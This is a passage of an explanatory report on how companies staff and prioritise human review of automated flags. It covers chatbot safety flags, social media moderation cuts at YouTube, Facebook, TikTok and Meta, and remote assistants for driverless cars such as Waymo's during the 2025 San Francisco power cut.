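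The gain could be much smaller than 16-fold in the suicide example, because those 1.8 million people already show explicit signs of danger and the software would have to distinguish serious cases from slightly less serious ones. If the full 16-fold gain did apply, 60 reviewers would reach about 10 per cent of the most urgent cases instead of 0.6 per cent.

Software can be weakest at identifying urgent cases. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) tested language models on sorting patients' messages by urgency. Two models were fairly reliable when they agreed that a patient could manage at home, but not when they agreed that a clinician should look at the message urgently. The test set contained only 26 emergencies, too few to show how often the models would miss one. The paper recommends that people keep reviewing every message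 a model marks as urgent or as an emergency.

Ranking also has to account for what a reviewer can do. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026), which concerns wrong answers from language models, argues that priority should depend on the risk of an error, the likely impact, the cost of the review and whether an intervention can help. In a test where reviewers could check a fifth of the answers, this fuller ranking and a ranking by risk alone performed nearly equally well on one measure. The fuller ranking did better on another, but that result depends on the test's assumptions about which errors a reviewer can fix.

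The argument also applies well to chatbots. A teenager with a linked parent account may be at somewhat lower risk than an adult who has named no trusted contact. But a reviewer can have the teenager's parents alerted within minutes, and may be able to do nothing for the adult except hope that the chatbot's advice works. If the company ranks flags by risk alone, its reviewers may spend their time on people they can't help.

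A case can become more or less urgent while it waits, which further complicates the ranking. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for social media, where a harmful post does more damage the more people see it. Two of the four researchers work at Meta. The paper describes three ways platforms rank posts: by the probability that a post breaks the rules, by that probability multiplied by its recent views, and by that probability multiplied by its predicted future views.

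An example from the paper shows how the two rules that count views can go wrong. In each period, one text post and one video arrive, and the only reviewer has time for one of them. An unreviewed text post does 2 units of harm per period for five periods, or 10 in total. An unreviewed video does 3 units in its first period. After that, it is equally likely to do no more harm or to do 6 units in each of the next four periods, so its expected total is 15.

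Both rules pick the new video every time, because it's doing more harm now and will probably do more later. The reviewer therefore never gets to the text posts, which results in 10 units of harm per period. But half the videos would have faded without review. If the reviewer waits one period and checks each new video only if it has become popular, the average harm falls to 8 units, because the time saved goes to text posts.

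Gocmen and colleagues turned this idea into a practical rule that limits how much a post's predicted future views can raise its priority. In simulations using real viewing histories of YouTube videos and invented violation probabilities, the rule prevented the same number of harmful views with 11 to 20 per cent fewer reviewer hours.

AI companies can borrow only part of this approach. Waiting a day may show whether an ambiguous user is writing a thriller, and the delay adds little risk if the user has plenty of time to change course. But the harm from a video builds up as more people watch it, while a gunman may do all of his harm in ten minutes. Reviewers should therefore look at a user who has named a day for an attack before one who has a higher score but has given no date.

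Any ranking leaves some flags at the bottom, and if new flags keep arriving above them, nobody will ever read them, though the company may still describe the flagged users as "in the queue". Setting aside some of the team's time for flags chosen at random would partly remedy this. If six of the 60 reviewers did this, they would read 1,080 a week, and the company would learn how often its system ranks a serious case too low to be read.

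### Samples and whole accounts

Random samples are good for measurement. Suppose 60 reviewers read 10,800 randomly chosen cases out of 1.8 million and find that 108 of them, or 1 per cent, need urgent help. The company can then be fairly confident that between about 15,000 and 21,000 people need urgent help in total. The sample wouldn't have to grow if the number of users doubled, because its accuracy depends almost entirely on its own size.

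But it does very little for the people outside it. The reviewers have found 108 people who need urgent help and know there are roughly 18,000 more, but they don't know who those people are.

Random sampling is also impractical for finding very rare threats that the classifier missed. At the medium threshold above, the classifier misses 60 threats among 1.2 billion users, or one in 20 million. A team of 60 reviewing randomly chosen unflagged users would take more than 35 years, on average, to find one. The company would do better to sample users who scored just below the threshold, or to trace complaints and news reports back to accounts.

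Grouping flags by account saves time without leaving anyone out. The examples so far have counted each person once, but a classifier may flag the same person many times. If each of the 121,140 flagged users had four flagged conversations, and different reviewers spent 10 minutes on each, the company would need almost 2,700 reviewers. If one reviewer read all four together in 15 minutes, it would need about 1,010. Decisions should also improve, because a reviewer would read the man's question about the rifle differently alongside his complaints about his former workplace.

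The work saved by grouping flags depends on people using one account. If someone opens a new account after each warning, the evidence is split across several cases. Grouping can also leave a case with too low a priority if the software adds an alarming new message to a case that a reviewer has already marked as low priority. A new flag has to be able to raise the priority of the whole case.

### Taking account of the queue before adding to it

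Software can also send fewer cases to reviewers when the queue is long. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) compares this with the usual practice on social media, where platforms tend to set two fixed thresholds. They automatically remove posts that score above the higher one, keep those below the lower one, and send the rest to reviewers. This directs reviewers to borderline cases but doesn't account for how busy they are.

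It can also send reviewers the wrong cases, as two invented kinds of account illustrate. In the first, the user is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, and either mistake causes a loss of 1 unit. Without a reviewer, the expected loss is 0.5 whether the software closes the account or leaves it open. In the second, one user in five is harmful. Leaving a harmful account open causes a loss of 4 units, and closing a harmless one causes a loss of 2. The software should leave these accounts open, because the expected loss is 0.8, compared with 1.6 for closing them.

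A fixed-threshold system treats accounts of the first kind as borderline and sends them to a reviewer, but leaves the second kind alone. Yet if reviewers are always right, a review prevents a loss of 0.5 units on an account of the first kind and 0.8 units on one of the second. Lykouris and Weng therefore compare the loss a review would prevent with the loss from delaying other cases. If the delay causes a loss of 0.3 units, both kinds are worth sending to a reviewer. At 0.6 units, only the second kind is worth sending, and at 0.9 units, neither is.

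Their method estimates the loss from delay using the number of similar posts already waiting, so the system becomes more selective about what it sends to reviewers as the queue grows. They prove that it does better in the long run than relying entirely on software or sending everything to people. If harmful posts stay visible for 100 times as long, the extra loss under either of those policies can grow about 100-fold, while the upper limit they prove for their own method's extra loss grows about tenfold.

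Lykouris and Weng also address a problem that the other methods tend to create. Reviewers' decisions become training data for the classifier, but they cover only the cases the software sends for review. If the software stops sending a certain kind of case during a busy month, the classifier stops learning about that kind. To prevent this, Lykouris and Weng reserve a priority place in the queue for a post whose label is mainly useful for training the classifier. Only one post can hold that place at a time, so these posts don't crowd out the others. They also put posts that take a similar time to review in a shared queue, which avoids the long waits caused by splitting up a team.

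The method can be unfair. Two people could write the same message, one on a quiet day and the other during a surge, and only the first would get a human decision. That may be acceptable for spam, but for possible violence a company would probably want a person to review every case above a set level of danger, however long the queue, and it would need enough staff to do so.

The mathematics also assumes that reviewers discover the true harm of everything they read, and that harm builds up steadily over a post's life. Neither assumption holds for a conversation that may or may not precede a shooting, so the size of the gains on social media is little help in predicting the gains for a chatbot.

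### Whether review has to grow with use

If twice as many people use a chatbot in the same way, the classifier produces twice as many flags, and the staffing formula gives twice as many reviewers. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to DoNews. In the threat example, growth to 1.2 billion would raise the number of reviewers needed from about 505 to 673.

IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) reports that ChatGPT gained 200 million weekly users in the two months to early November. Suppose a review team could just keep up with the flags from 1 billion users, and the company hired nobody while use rose steadily to 1.2 billion over two months. The wait for review would then be a little under a week, which might not worry anyone. If use and the team both stayed at that level, the wait would reach about six weeks half a year later.

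Better software can let use grow for a while with few extra reviewers. If the company halves the false-positive rate, it can double its users with almost no extra reviewers, since nearly all the work comes from false alarms. Grouping flags by account and ranking them better also save time, and model reviewers could add capacity by taking the easy cases, as *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes. But each improvement covers only a certain amount of growth. To cover a second doubling, the company has to halve the false-positive rate again.

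*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) makes a more pessimistic version of this argument about people who have to approve AI output in high-risk fields. If the work grows by a percentage each year while capacity grows by a fixed amount, the reviewers eventually fall behind, and extra hiring delays this surprisingly little. In a simplified case, a team that starts with twice the capacity it needs falls behind after 1.7 years if the work grows by 50 per cent a year. Doubling the team adds only another 1.7 years. If the work grew by 10 per cent a year instead, the original team would keep up for more than seven years.

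The paper proposes requiring people to identify themselves and wait before they can submit more than a normal amount of work for review, and acknowledges that this would weaken privacy and due process. An AI company could slow the growth of its review queue by raising its thresholds for flagging or by releasing risky features more gradually.

For a chatbot, the argument has two weaknesses. The first is that ChatGPT already has about one weekly user for every seven people in the world, so the number of users can't keep growing by 50 per cent a year for long. Flags per user could still rise, for instance if people confide in chatbots more or the company starts looking for a new kind of harm, as OpenAI did with self-harm. The second is that a company doesn't have to hire a fixed number of reviewers each year. Revenue tends to grow with use, so the company can pay for more reviewers as it gains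 customers.

These reviewers may be affordable. Tonneau and colleagues assumed that English-language moderators earn $20 an hour. At that wage, the 673 reviewers in the threat example would cost about $28 million a year, or just over 2 cents per weekly user. The 10,000 in the suicide example would cost about $416 million a year, or roughly $4 for each of ChatGPT's 100 million or so paying users. These figures exclude managers, offices and counselling, and investigators who can assess a threat would earn considerably more than $20 an hour. Even at three times the cost, a company of OpenAI's size could afford to have people read every flag in the threat example.

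Reading every conversation with signs of suicidal planning would be much harder to justify. The company would have to find 10,000 people who can judge suicidal intent across dozens of languages, and protect them from the kind of distress the Kenyan labellers described. Strangers would also be reading the private conversations of 1.8 million people every week.

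## What happened when social platforms cut human moderation

A company can calculate from its staffing how many flags will go unread, but not how much harm will follow. The best evidence about the harm comes from social media, where companies have reduced human review on a large scale. In March 2020 the pandemic forced them to send moderators home. More recently, TikTok and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, have moved towards smaller moderation teams and given more of the work to software.

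### YouTube removed more of everything

YouTube's software normally flags suspicious videos for people to review. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19*, those reviewers decide every quarter that millions of the flagged videos break no rules. When the pandemic greatly reduced its review capacity, YouTube chose to let software remove videos without human review, accepting that this would cause more mistakes. The alternative was to remove only what the remaining staff had time to check, which would have left more harmful videos up.

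The counts below come from YouTube's transparency reports, as Tubefilter (2020) gave them, and the last two rows follow from the first three.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated videos as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

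YouTube wrote that removals more than doubled, though they rose from 6.1 million to 11.4 million, which is about 1.9 times as many. In violent extremism and child safety, where YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy, removals more than tripled. The extra child safety removals included dares and challenges that people had posted innocently.

It's hard to tell how much good the extra removals did. If the reinstated videos were the only mistakes, YouTube removed about 5.2 million more harmful videos than in the previous quarter and made 120,000 more mistakes. But fewer than 3 per cent of removals led to an appeal. If the removals nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, YouTube removed only about 1.2 million more harmful videos and made 4.1 million more mistakes. The true figures are presumably somewhere in between, as with Anthropic's account bans. The Financial Times,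 quoted in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2020), wrote that the extra removals included "a significant proportion that broke no rules".

YouTube limited the damage from its mistakes. It normally gives a creator a strike for breaking the rules and can remove the whole channel after several strikes. During this period, it didn't issue strikes for videos that software had removed without human review, unless it was very confident that they broke the rules. It also assigned extra staff to appeals. The number of channels it removed stayed at roughly 2 million, which suggests that most people affected by the additional mistakes lost a video and not their channel.

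By September YouTube was bringing back more moderators. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that the machines "couldn't be as precise as humans", Tubefilter reported.

### Facebook and Instagram missed more self-harm

Facebook, as Meta was then called, also sent its reviewers home in March 2020. Its figures for suicide and self-injury content moved in the opposite direction from YouTube's removals. The table shows how many posts, comments and other items the company acted on, usually by removing them or covering them with a warning.

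| Quarter | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2019 | 2.5 million | 846,000 |
| October–December 2019 | 5 million | 897,000 |
| January–March 2020 | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| April–June 2020 | 911,000 | 275,000 |
| July–September 2020 | 1.3 million | 1.3 million |
| October–December 2020 | 2.5 million | 3.4 million |

The figures up to June 2020 come from Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020), and the later figures come from its next two reports.

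Between the first and second quarters of 2020, action on suicide and self-injury content fell by 46 per cent on Facebook and 79 per cent on Instagram. In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice-president for integrity, blamed the shortage of reviewers and wrote that the company relied heavily on people to review suicide, self-injury and child exploitation content (Rosen, 2020). Reviewers' decisions also help software find identical or nearly identical copies. When a reviewer doesn't get to a harmful image, the company may miss its copies too, so a few missed reviews can prevent many more removals.

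Enforcement in other categories held up better. Facebook acted on 22.5 million items of hate speech, up from 9.6 million, because the company had expanded its automatic detection in several languages. Action on child nudity and sexual exploitation rose slightly on Facebook but fell by half on Instagram. The company lost reviewers on both services, so the effect must have depended a good deal on what its software could do without them.

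Users also lost most of their chance to appeal. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* reported that appeals fell to nearly zero in every category. People could still say they disagreed with a decision, but Facebook warned that it probably wouldn't look at the content again. It did restore some posts without an appeal, including 533,000 removed under its terrorism rules. That was about 6 per cent of the number it acted on under those rules that quarter.

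The reviewers' return is the best evidence that their absence mattered. Rosen (2020) reported in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* that action on suicide and self-injury on Instagram was back at 1.3 million items. In the following quarter, the figures roughly doubled on Facebook and rose even faster on Instagram. Rosen (2021) attributed both increases to "increased reviewer capacity" in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Fourth Quarter 2020*. The company was still "slowly" regaining its workforce nine months after sending people home.

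### Two ways to run short of reviewers

YouTube and Facebook dealt differently with the flags that nobody had time to read. YouTube let software act on more of them and wrongly removed more content. Facebook gave its remaining reviewers the most harmful suicide and self-injury content, and acted on much less of this type of content overall.

Facebook didn't describe this as a general policy of leaving harmful posts up, and its hate speech figures look more like YouTube's. The difference may come from the type of content. Software can remove a suspicious video and restore it a week later, usually without much harm. A post about self-injury might encourage others to hurt themselves, but it might also be how someone tells their friends that they need help, so removing every doubtful post could do real damage.

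Several things make the comparison less clean than it looks:

- On Facebook, most of the fall came too early. Action on suicide and self-injury had already dropped from 5 million items to 1.7 million by the end of March, when reviewers had been at home for a few weeks at most. That accounts for about 80 per cent of the total decline. Instagram is the better test, because its figure was rising until reviewers left.
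- People behaved differently in lockdown. They may have uploaded more, posted more about distress, or had more time to appeal.
- Both companies changed their software in the same months. YouTube lowered the standard of certainty it needed for a removal, and Facebook extended its automatic tools to more languages.
- The counting changed. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* explains that from June 2020 the appeals total left out complaints about measures such as age restrictions. If the earlier figure still included those, appeals against removals rose by more than the table shows. Meta also revised its 2020 figures for suicide and self-injury on Facebook, according to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments*.

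The missing appeals are a bigger problem than any of these. YouTube appears to have made more mistakes than Facebook partly because it kept appeals, which exposed them. Facebook may have removed many posts that broke no rules when it automated hate speech removal, but hardly anyone could appeal.

A count of actions doesn't measure harm either. If people post half as much harmful material, a platform that moderates just as well as before will remove half as much. Prevalence, the share of all views that go to content that breaks the rules, is a better measure. Facebook estimated that suicide and self-injury content made up less than 0.05 per cent of views on each service, but that is only an upper limit, and the real figure could have doubled without exceeding it. The shortage of reviewers also made its own effects harder to measure, because Facebook put removing harmful content ahead of measuring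 it and produced no figure that quarter for nudity or for violent and graphic content, which it normally measures more precisely.

The fall on Instagram and the later recovery still seem too large to explain away. They are good evidence that, with the software of 2020, human reviewers found a lot of self-harm material that would otherwise have stayed up. The figures don't show how many users that material harmed.

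### TikTok's shrinking teams in Europe

The recent cuts differ from those of 2020 because the companies chose them, and because language models can now do work that filters did badly then. Europe has the most detailed figures because the Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish regular reports on their moderation.

TikTok had 3,738 moderators covering the EU in the first half of 2026, down 41 per cent from 6,354 in October 2024, according to Drecksler's *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). The decline seems to have stopped for now, as TikTok had added 64 moderators since its previous report. Its EU audience grew by 12 per cent in a year, from 169 million users in the first half of 2025 (TikTok, *Digital Services Act*, 2025) to 189 million, and there is now one moderator for roughly every 50,000 users.

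Israel (2026), in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, reported that layoffs in Ireland and Spain affected hundreds of workers while the platforms turned to AI and moved some of the work elsewhere. If moderators in another country take over the same queue, people are still reviewing the posts, but they may know less about the place the posts come from.

TikTok removed about 104 million items in the EU in the first half of 2026, and software removed 94.1 per cent of them without human review. The rest still came to about 6 million removals.

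The error rate is harder to interpret. In October 2024, TikTok said its automated moderation of videos and ads was 99.1 per cent accurate, according to Euronews (2024). For the second half of 2025, Global Dating Insights reported that later checks had confirmed 97.6 per cent of automated decisions. The apparent error rate therefore rose from 0.9 to 2.4 per cent while the moderation staff shrank, but the change could be entirely due to what TikTok counted. The later report also covered comments for the first time, along with live streams and product listings, and a short comment can be harder to judge than an advertisement.

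If the 2.4 per cent rate held, TikTok's software wrongly removed about 2.3 million items in the EU in the first half of 2026. The accuracy figure covers only the software's decisions, so it excludes harmful videos that the software didn't detect, which is where having fewer moderators might do the most damage.

A total for the whole EU also hides large differences between languages. TikTok acknowledged in 2024 that some problems are "highly localised in terms of language and region" and require cultural knowledge. Yet Euronews found that TikTok had no moderators for Maltese or Irish. Speakers of those languages had to rely on software, moderators working in another language, or other users noticing a problem. Tonneau and colleagues' results for Arabic suggest that even a language with a fair number of moderators can have too few.

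### Meta's move from contractors to models

Meta changed its approach to moderation in two separate steps. In January 2025, it kept searching for illegal and severe violations but began to rely more on users to report less serious ones. It started replacing reviewers with language models on a large scale only later.

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce more advanced AI systems "over the next few years" and rely less on outside vendors. The change seems to have happened faster than that. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which summarises a Financial Times report from June, models had already replaced half of all requests for human review. Meta planned to have them handle 90% of tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson,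 2026) covers the same plan, but its headline overstates the reported figure, which refers to tasks in some categories rather than to staff.

Contractors lose their jobs first. In Barcelona, the Canadian company Telus International laid off 2,062 people in 2025 after its contract with Meta ended. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reported that a minority union, FIST, had sued both companies to have the layoffs cancelled. The union alleges that they were retaliation for legal action that more than half of the affected workers had started over pay discrimination based on language and origin. Telus had agreed the layoffs with the main unions. It isn't clear that AI models took these jobs, though the case is often described as being about AI. Telus attributed the layoffs to the end of the contract, and the lawsuit attributes them to retaliation.

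### The case for Meta's change

Meta argues that models do the work better than people. In its tests since March, models made 13 per cent fewer errors than people and caught 10 per cent more violations. One system found 5,000 attempts a day to steal users' login details that no review team had caught. Another caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as reviewers, with over 60 per cent fewer mistakes.

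Some of this is plausible for reasons unrelated to intelligence. A login from a new place, a password change and a profile edit each look harmless to a reviewer who sees only one of them, but software can check all three together. Software can also work through the night and handle more posts in a particular language when a crisis begins. Meta says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. That could greatly help speakers of small languages that have never had a moderator.

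Meta also wants models to take over repetitive reviews of graphic content. The Kenyan labellers' accounts of the distress such work caused them make this a serious argument for automation. A company could spare workers that distress without sacking them, by giving them other work or paying for proper counselling, but a person or a model would still have to review the images.

Meta's published error rates partly support its case. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company uses samples to estimate precision, the share of its removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported precision of more than 90 per cent on Facebook and more than 87 per cent on Instagram. By the end of the first half of 2026, the figures were around 91 and 92 per cent, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. The share of mistaken removals on Instagram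 therefore fell from almost 13 per cent to about 8 per cent in less than a year, while models took on more of the work.

In one episode in late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). A human team also makes many mistakes, but the number is unlikely to double overnight.

### What the error rates leave out

Moderation can become more precise because a company finds less violating content. Meta reported in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* that the January 2025 changes had cut mistakes in half. Social Media Today objected that any platform that removes less will wrongly remove less, and pointed to a steep fall in Meta's action on bullying and harassment. Meta was also finding less such content before users complained.

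Meta says prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of harm, so users weren't seeing more of it. If that is right, much of what it stopped removing can't have mattered greatly. But the prevalence figures can't settle the question, because they can change when reviewers label samples differently, even if the amount of harm stays the same. In the third quarter of 2025, prevalence rose for bullying on Facebook, and for nudity and graphic violence on both Facebook and Instagram. Meta attributed this largely to changes in reviewer training, which affected how reviewers labeled the samples.

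The 2026 figures have a similar weakness. In March Meta said it would use AI to help measure prevalence, starting with its next report. That report shows nudity on Facebook falling from 0.10–0.11 per cent of views to 0.07–0.08 per cent, which Meta credits to language models. It also shows violent and graphic content rising by about a third on Facebook and about half on Instagram. Meta attributes the rise to real-world events, and a war or a widely filmed shooting could have that effect. But Meta was changing its moderators and its measuring method in the same half-year, so outsiders can't separate the effects of those changes from the effect of events.

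Some Meta employees doubt the company's move to AI moderation. One told the Financial Times that the models still remove or hide harmless posts and that there isn't enough oversight for such a rapid change, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Internal critics also said the company has too few ways to measure how well the models perform. Meta rejects this, and says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it compares each system with its most experienced reviewers and deploys it only once it consistently does better than current methods.

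The tests Meta chose to publish in March cover scams, impersonation, stolen accounts and sexual solicitation. None covers suicide or self-injury, where losing reviewers seems to have done the most damage in 2020. An average improvement of 13 per cent could combine a large gain on scams with a loss on self-harm. Today's models are much better at context than the filters of 2020, so a repeat of Instagram's 79 per cent fall seems unlikely, but Meta could show this directly by publishing its results for suicide and self-injury.

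Meta also trained the models on past decisions by human reviewers, including decisions on appeals. As reviewers leave, Meta has fewer new decisions to train on, and the old ones will become outdated.

TikTok's 97.6 per cent and Meta's 91 or 92 per cent can't be used to rank the two companies because they measure different things. TikTok's figure covers automated decisions in Europe, while Meta's covers removals worldwide by both software and people. Each company also checks its own decisions against its own rules.

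### From public posts to private conversations

An AI company short of reviewers faces the same choice that YouTube and Facebook did, but acting on every flag could harm its users much more. OpenAI can't undo a police visit the way YouTube could restore a wrongly removed video. YouTube's treatment of strikes is therefore a useful model. Software could pause a chat or an account on its own, and people would make the decisions that are hard to reverse. Meta similarly says that people will still play a key role in appeals against account closures and in reports to the police. EU law also requires some human involvement in appeals.

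The difference between hate speech and self-harm in 2020 probably also applies to chatbots. Facebook's software worked best on material it could recognise from the post alone. The cases that matter most to a chatbot company's reviewers tend to depend on who is writing and why. Today's models can read the whole conversation and will get more of these right. A company relying on them would still need people to check a sample of their decisions, and Facebook's missing prevalence figures show how easily a company can give up that work when it's short of staff.

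Cutting a team is also quicker than rebuilding one. If OpenAI dismissed its reviewers and found six months later that it needed them, it would have to recruit and train new ones while the backlog grew.

Evidence from social platforms applies less well to AI products where it depends on posts being public. Outsiders can test a social network's moderation because they can see the posts. Caitlin Carlson of Seattle University and a colleague reported 300 Facebook posts that they believed broke the rules, and Facebook took down only about half, according to Gizmodo. Nobody outside OpenAI can search ChatGPT conversations for dangerous ones. Researchers can simulate users, as Transluce did, but that tests the model's replies, not whether a reviewer notices a real person in trouble. If an AI company's review got much worse, the public might learn of it only from a lawsuit or a former employee.

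A chatbot company also gets much less help from its users. In the third quarter of 2020, Facebook found only 26 per cent of the bullying it acted on before anyone reported it, and users reported the rest first. If the man with the rifle had posted his complaints on Facebook, a former colleague might have seen them and told someone. In a private chat, only he knows what he has written, and he has no reason to report himself. Meta could stop searching for some kinds of harm and wait for complaints, but a chatbot company that did the same would hear about very little of that harm.

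A social network doesn't write its users' posts, so when moderation fails, harmful posts stay up and people keep seeing them. ChatGPT, however, writes its own replies and has been trained to refuse dangerous requests, so it would still refuse most of them if OpenAI lost all its reviewers. The experience of 2020 therefore probably exaggerates how much losing reviewers would weaken an AI company's protection against harmful replies.

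Evidence from social platforms may understate what is lost without human review of AI conversations when a user is already planning violence, which few are. Most posts that a moderator misses do a little harm to each person who sees them, while a missed conversation about killing someone usually does none, because most people who write about it never try. But when a user does mean it, a reviewer may be the only person who could warn the victims.

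## Remote staff behind driverless cars

Reviewers at an AI company or a social network usually see a problem after it has happened. Driverless-car companies also employ people who help while the cars are running, and cars stop in the road when those people fall behind.

### Advice and remote driving

When a driverless taxi comes to a street half blocked by a lorry, its software may be unable to determine whether the lorry is parked or about to move. The car sends a query to an operations centre, where an assistant looks at the scene and suggests a way round. The software checks that the suggestion is safe and carries it out, steering and braking throughout. Companies call this remote assistance. It differs from remote driving, in which a person at a desk controls the car directly.

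Most of what the public knows about this work comes from seven companies' replies to Edward Markey, a US senator who questioned them in February 2026. Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks, compared its remote staff to the dispatchers who advise human drivers. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, wrote that an exchange between a car and a remote assistant typically lasts seconds, after which the assistant is free to help another car. Some questions are trivial, such as whether the last passenger left the car clean. Waymo also said its software settles the vast majority of questions before a person answers.

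A slow connection matters much more for remote driving than for remote advice. Signals typically take about 150 milliseconds to travel between a Waymo car and the company's American centres, and 250 milliseconds for its centres abroad. At 30 miles an hour, a car covers more than three metres in 250 milliseconds. That delay could be dangerous if someone were steering the car, but it makes little difference to someone judging whether a road is closed.

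Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. An operator can take over only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and can't drive it faster than 10 miles an hour. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two low-speed crashes in Austin, Texas, in which remote operators drove one car over a kerb into a metal fence and another into a construction barricade. Electrek (2026) reported a further crash under remote control in Houston, at 2 miles an hour. Tesla doesn't publish how often its operators drive, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate for remote driving.

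Advice from remote staff can also be dangerous. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. Waymo's software is supposed to reject unsafe suggestions, but it followed this one.

### How many cars each assistant covers

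Waymo's chief safety officer told a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026 that some of the company's assistants work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Two weeks later, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gave the first useful staffing figures. About 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars.

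The table shows what the companies told Markey in February and March.

| Company | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? | Where they work | Number on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No, apart from a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | About 70 |
| Tesla | Yes, as a last resort | Texas and California | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | No | United States | Not disclosed |
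| Aurora | No | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
| Motional | No | Nevada | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | No | Michigan | Not disclosed |
| Nuro | No | United States | Not disclosed |

Waymo's figure of 70 remote assistants counts only those on duty at one moment. Keeping 70 on duty day and night takes nearly 300 employees working 40-hour weeks, or about one for every ten of Waymo's 3,000 cars. Some of those cars will be parked or charging at any moment, so each assistant on duty covers fewer than 43 cars in traffic.

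The number of rides is a better guide to how much help the cars can be getting. Seventy assistants on duty at all times provide 11,760 hours of work a week, while Waymo's cars provide over 400,000 rides and drive over four million miles. Even if the assistants were never idle, they would have less than two minutes for each ride, or for about ten miles of driving, including empty journeys. The figures therefore support Waymo's claim that people aren't secretly driving its cars.

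Cruise, a former Waymo rival owned by General Motors, seems to have needed far more people per car than Waymo. *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (Guillaud, 2026) cites a New York Times investigation that put Cruise's support staff at 1.5 workers per car. At that rate, Waymo would need 4,500 people. The comparison is loose because Cruise's figure may include workers who did other jobs.

Tesla's ratio of remote staff to cars is unknown. The company had registered 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas by late November 2026, but riders had logged only 518 of them (Hale, 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*). In October, Waymo still drove about seven times as many miles a week nationally as Tesla (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). Earlier in the year, Electrek had cited Robotaxi Tracker data showing only about 26 active Tesla robotaxis across Austin, Dallas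 and Houston. Even allowing for different ways of counting, Tesla's fleet has grown very quickly, and the company hasn't disclosed whether its remote staff grew with it.

### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights began to go dark as early as noon. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it's safe to go. This worked well enough for several hours.

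At about five o'clock, the number of these requests to remote assistants rose far above normal. Waymo (2026) explained in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that cars making such a request wait until someone answers. The assistants fell behind, so some cars stood still at dark junctions and added to the congestion.

An ambulance sent out at 5:14 encountered a stopped Waymo on its way and arrived 40 minutes late, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Emergency staff called Waymo's hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55. Another Waymo blocked a fire crew. The hotline was overloaded, and one emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold.

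Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and tried to park its cars or bring them back. That didn't immediately free the cars already stuck in traffic, and the city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m. The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved Waymos blocking public transport.

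Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) wrongly reported the stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. After more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo's staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, and emergency workers moved at least two others.

The stops include some caused by ordinary traffic jams rather than slow answers. The cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The software could mostly do the driving, but Waymo had programmed it to request human checks more often than people could answer. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars.

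### What Waymo changed

Waymo acknowledged in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published within days of the power cut, that it had set its confirmation rules during its early deployment and now had to adapt them to a larger fleet. A rule that produces a few questions an hour from 50 cars can produce far too many from 800 when they all meet the same problem.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in questions about dark signals, so its staff can respond sooner. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of questions. Waymo said at a city hearing in March 2026 that it had also improved its staffing for major incidents, but it couldn't say how many people it had added.

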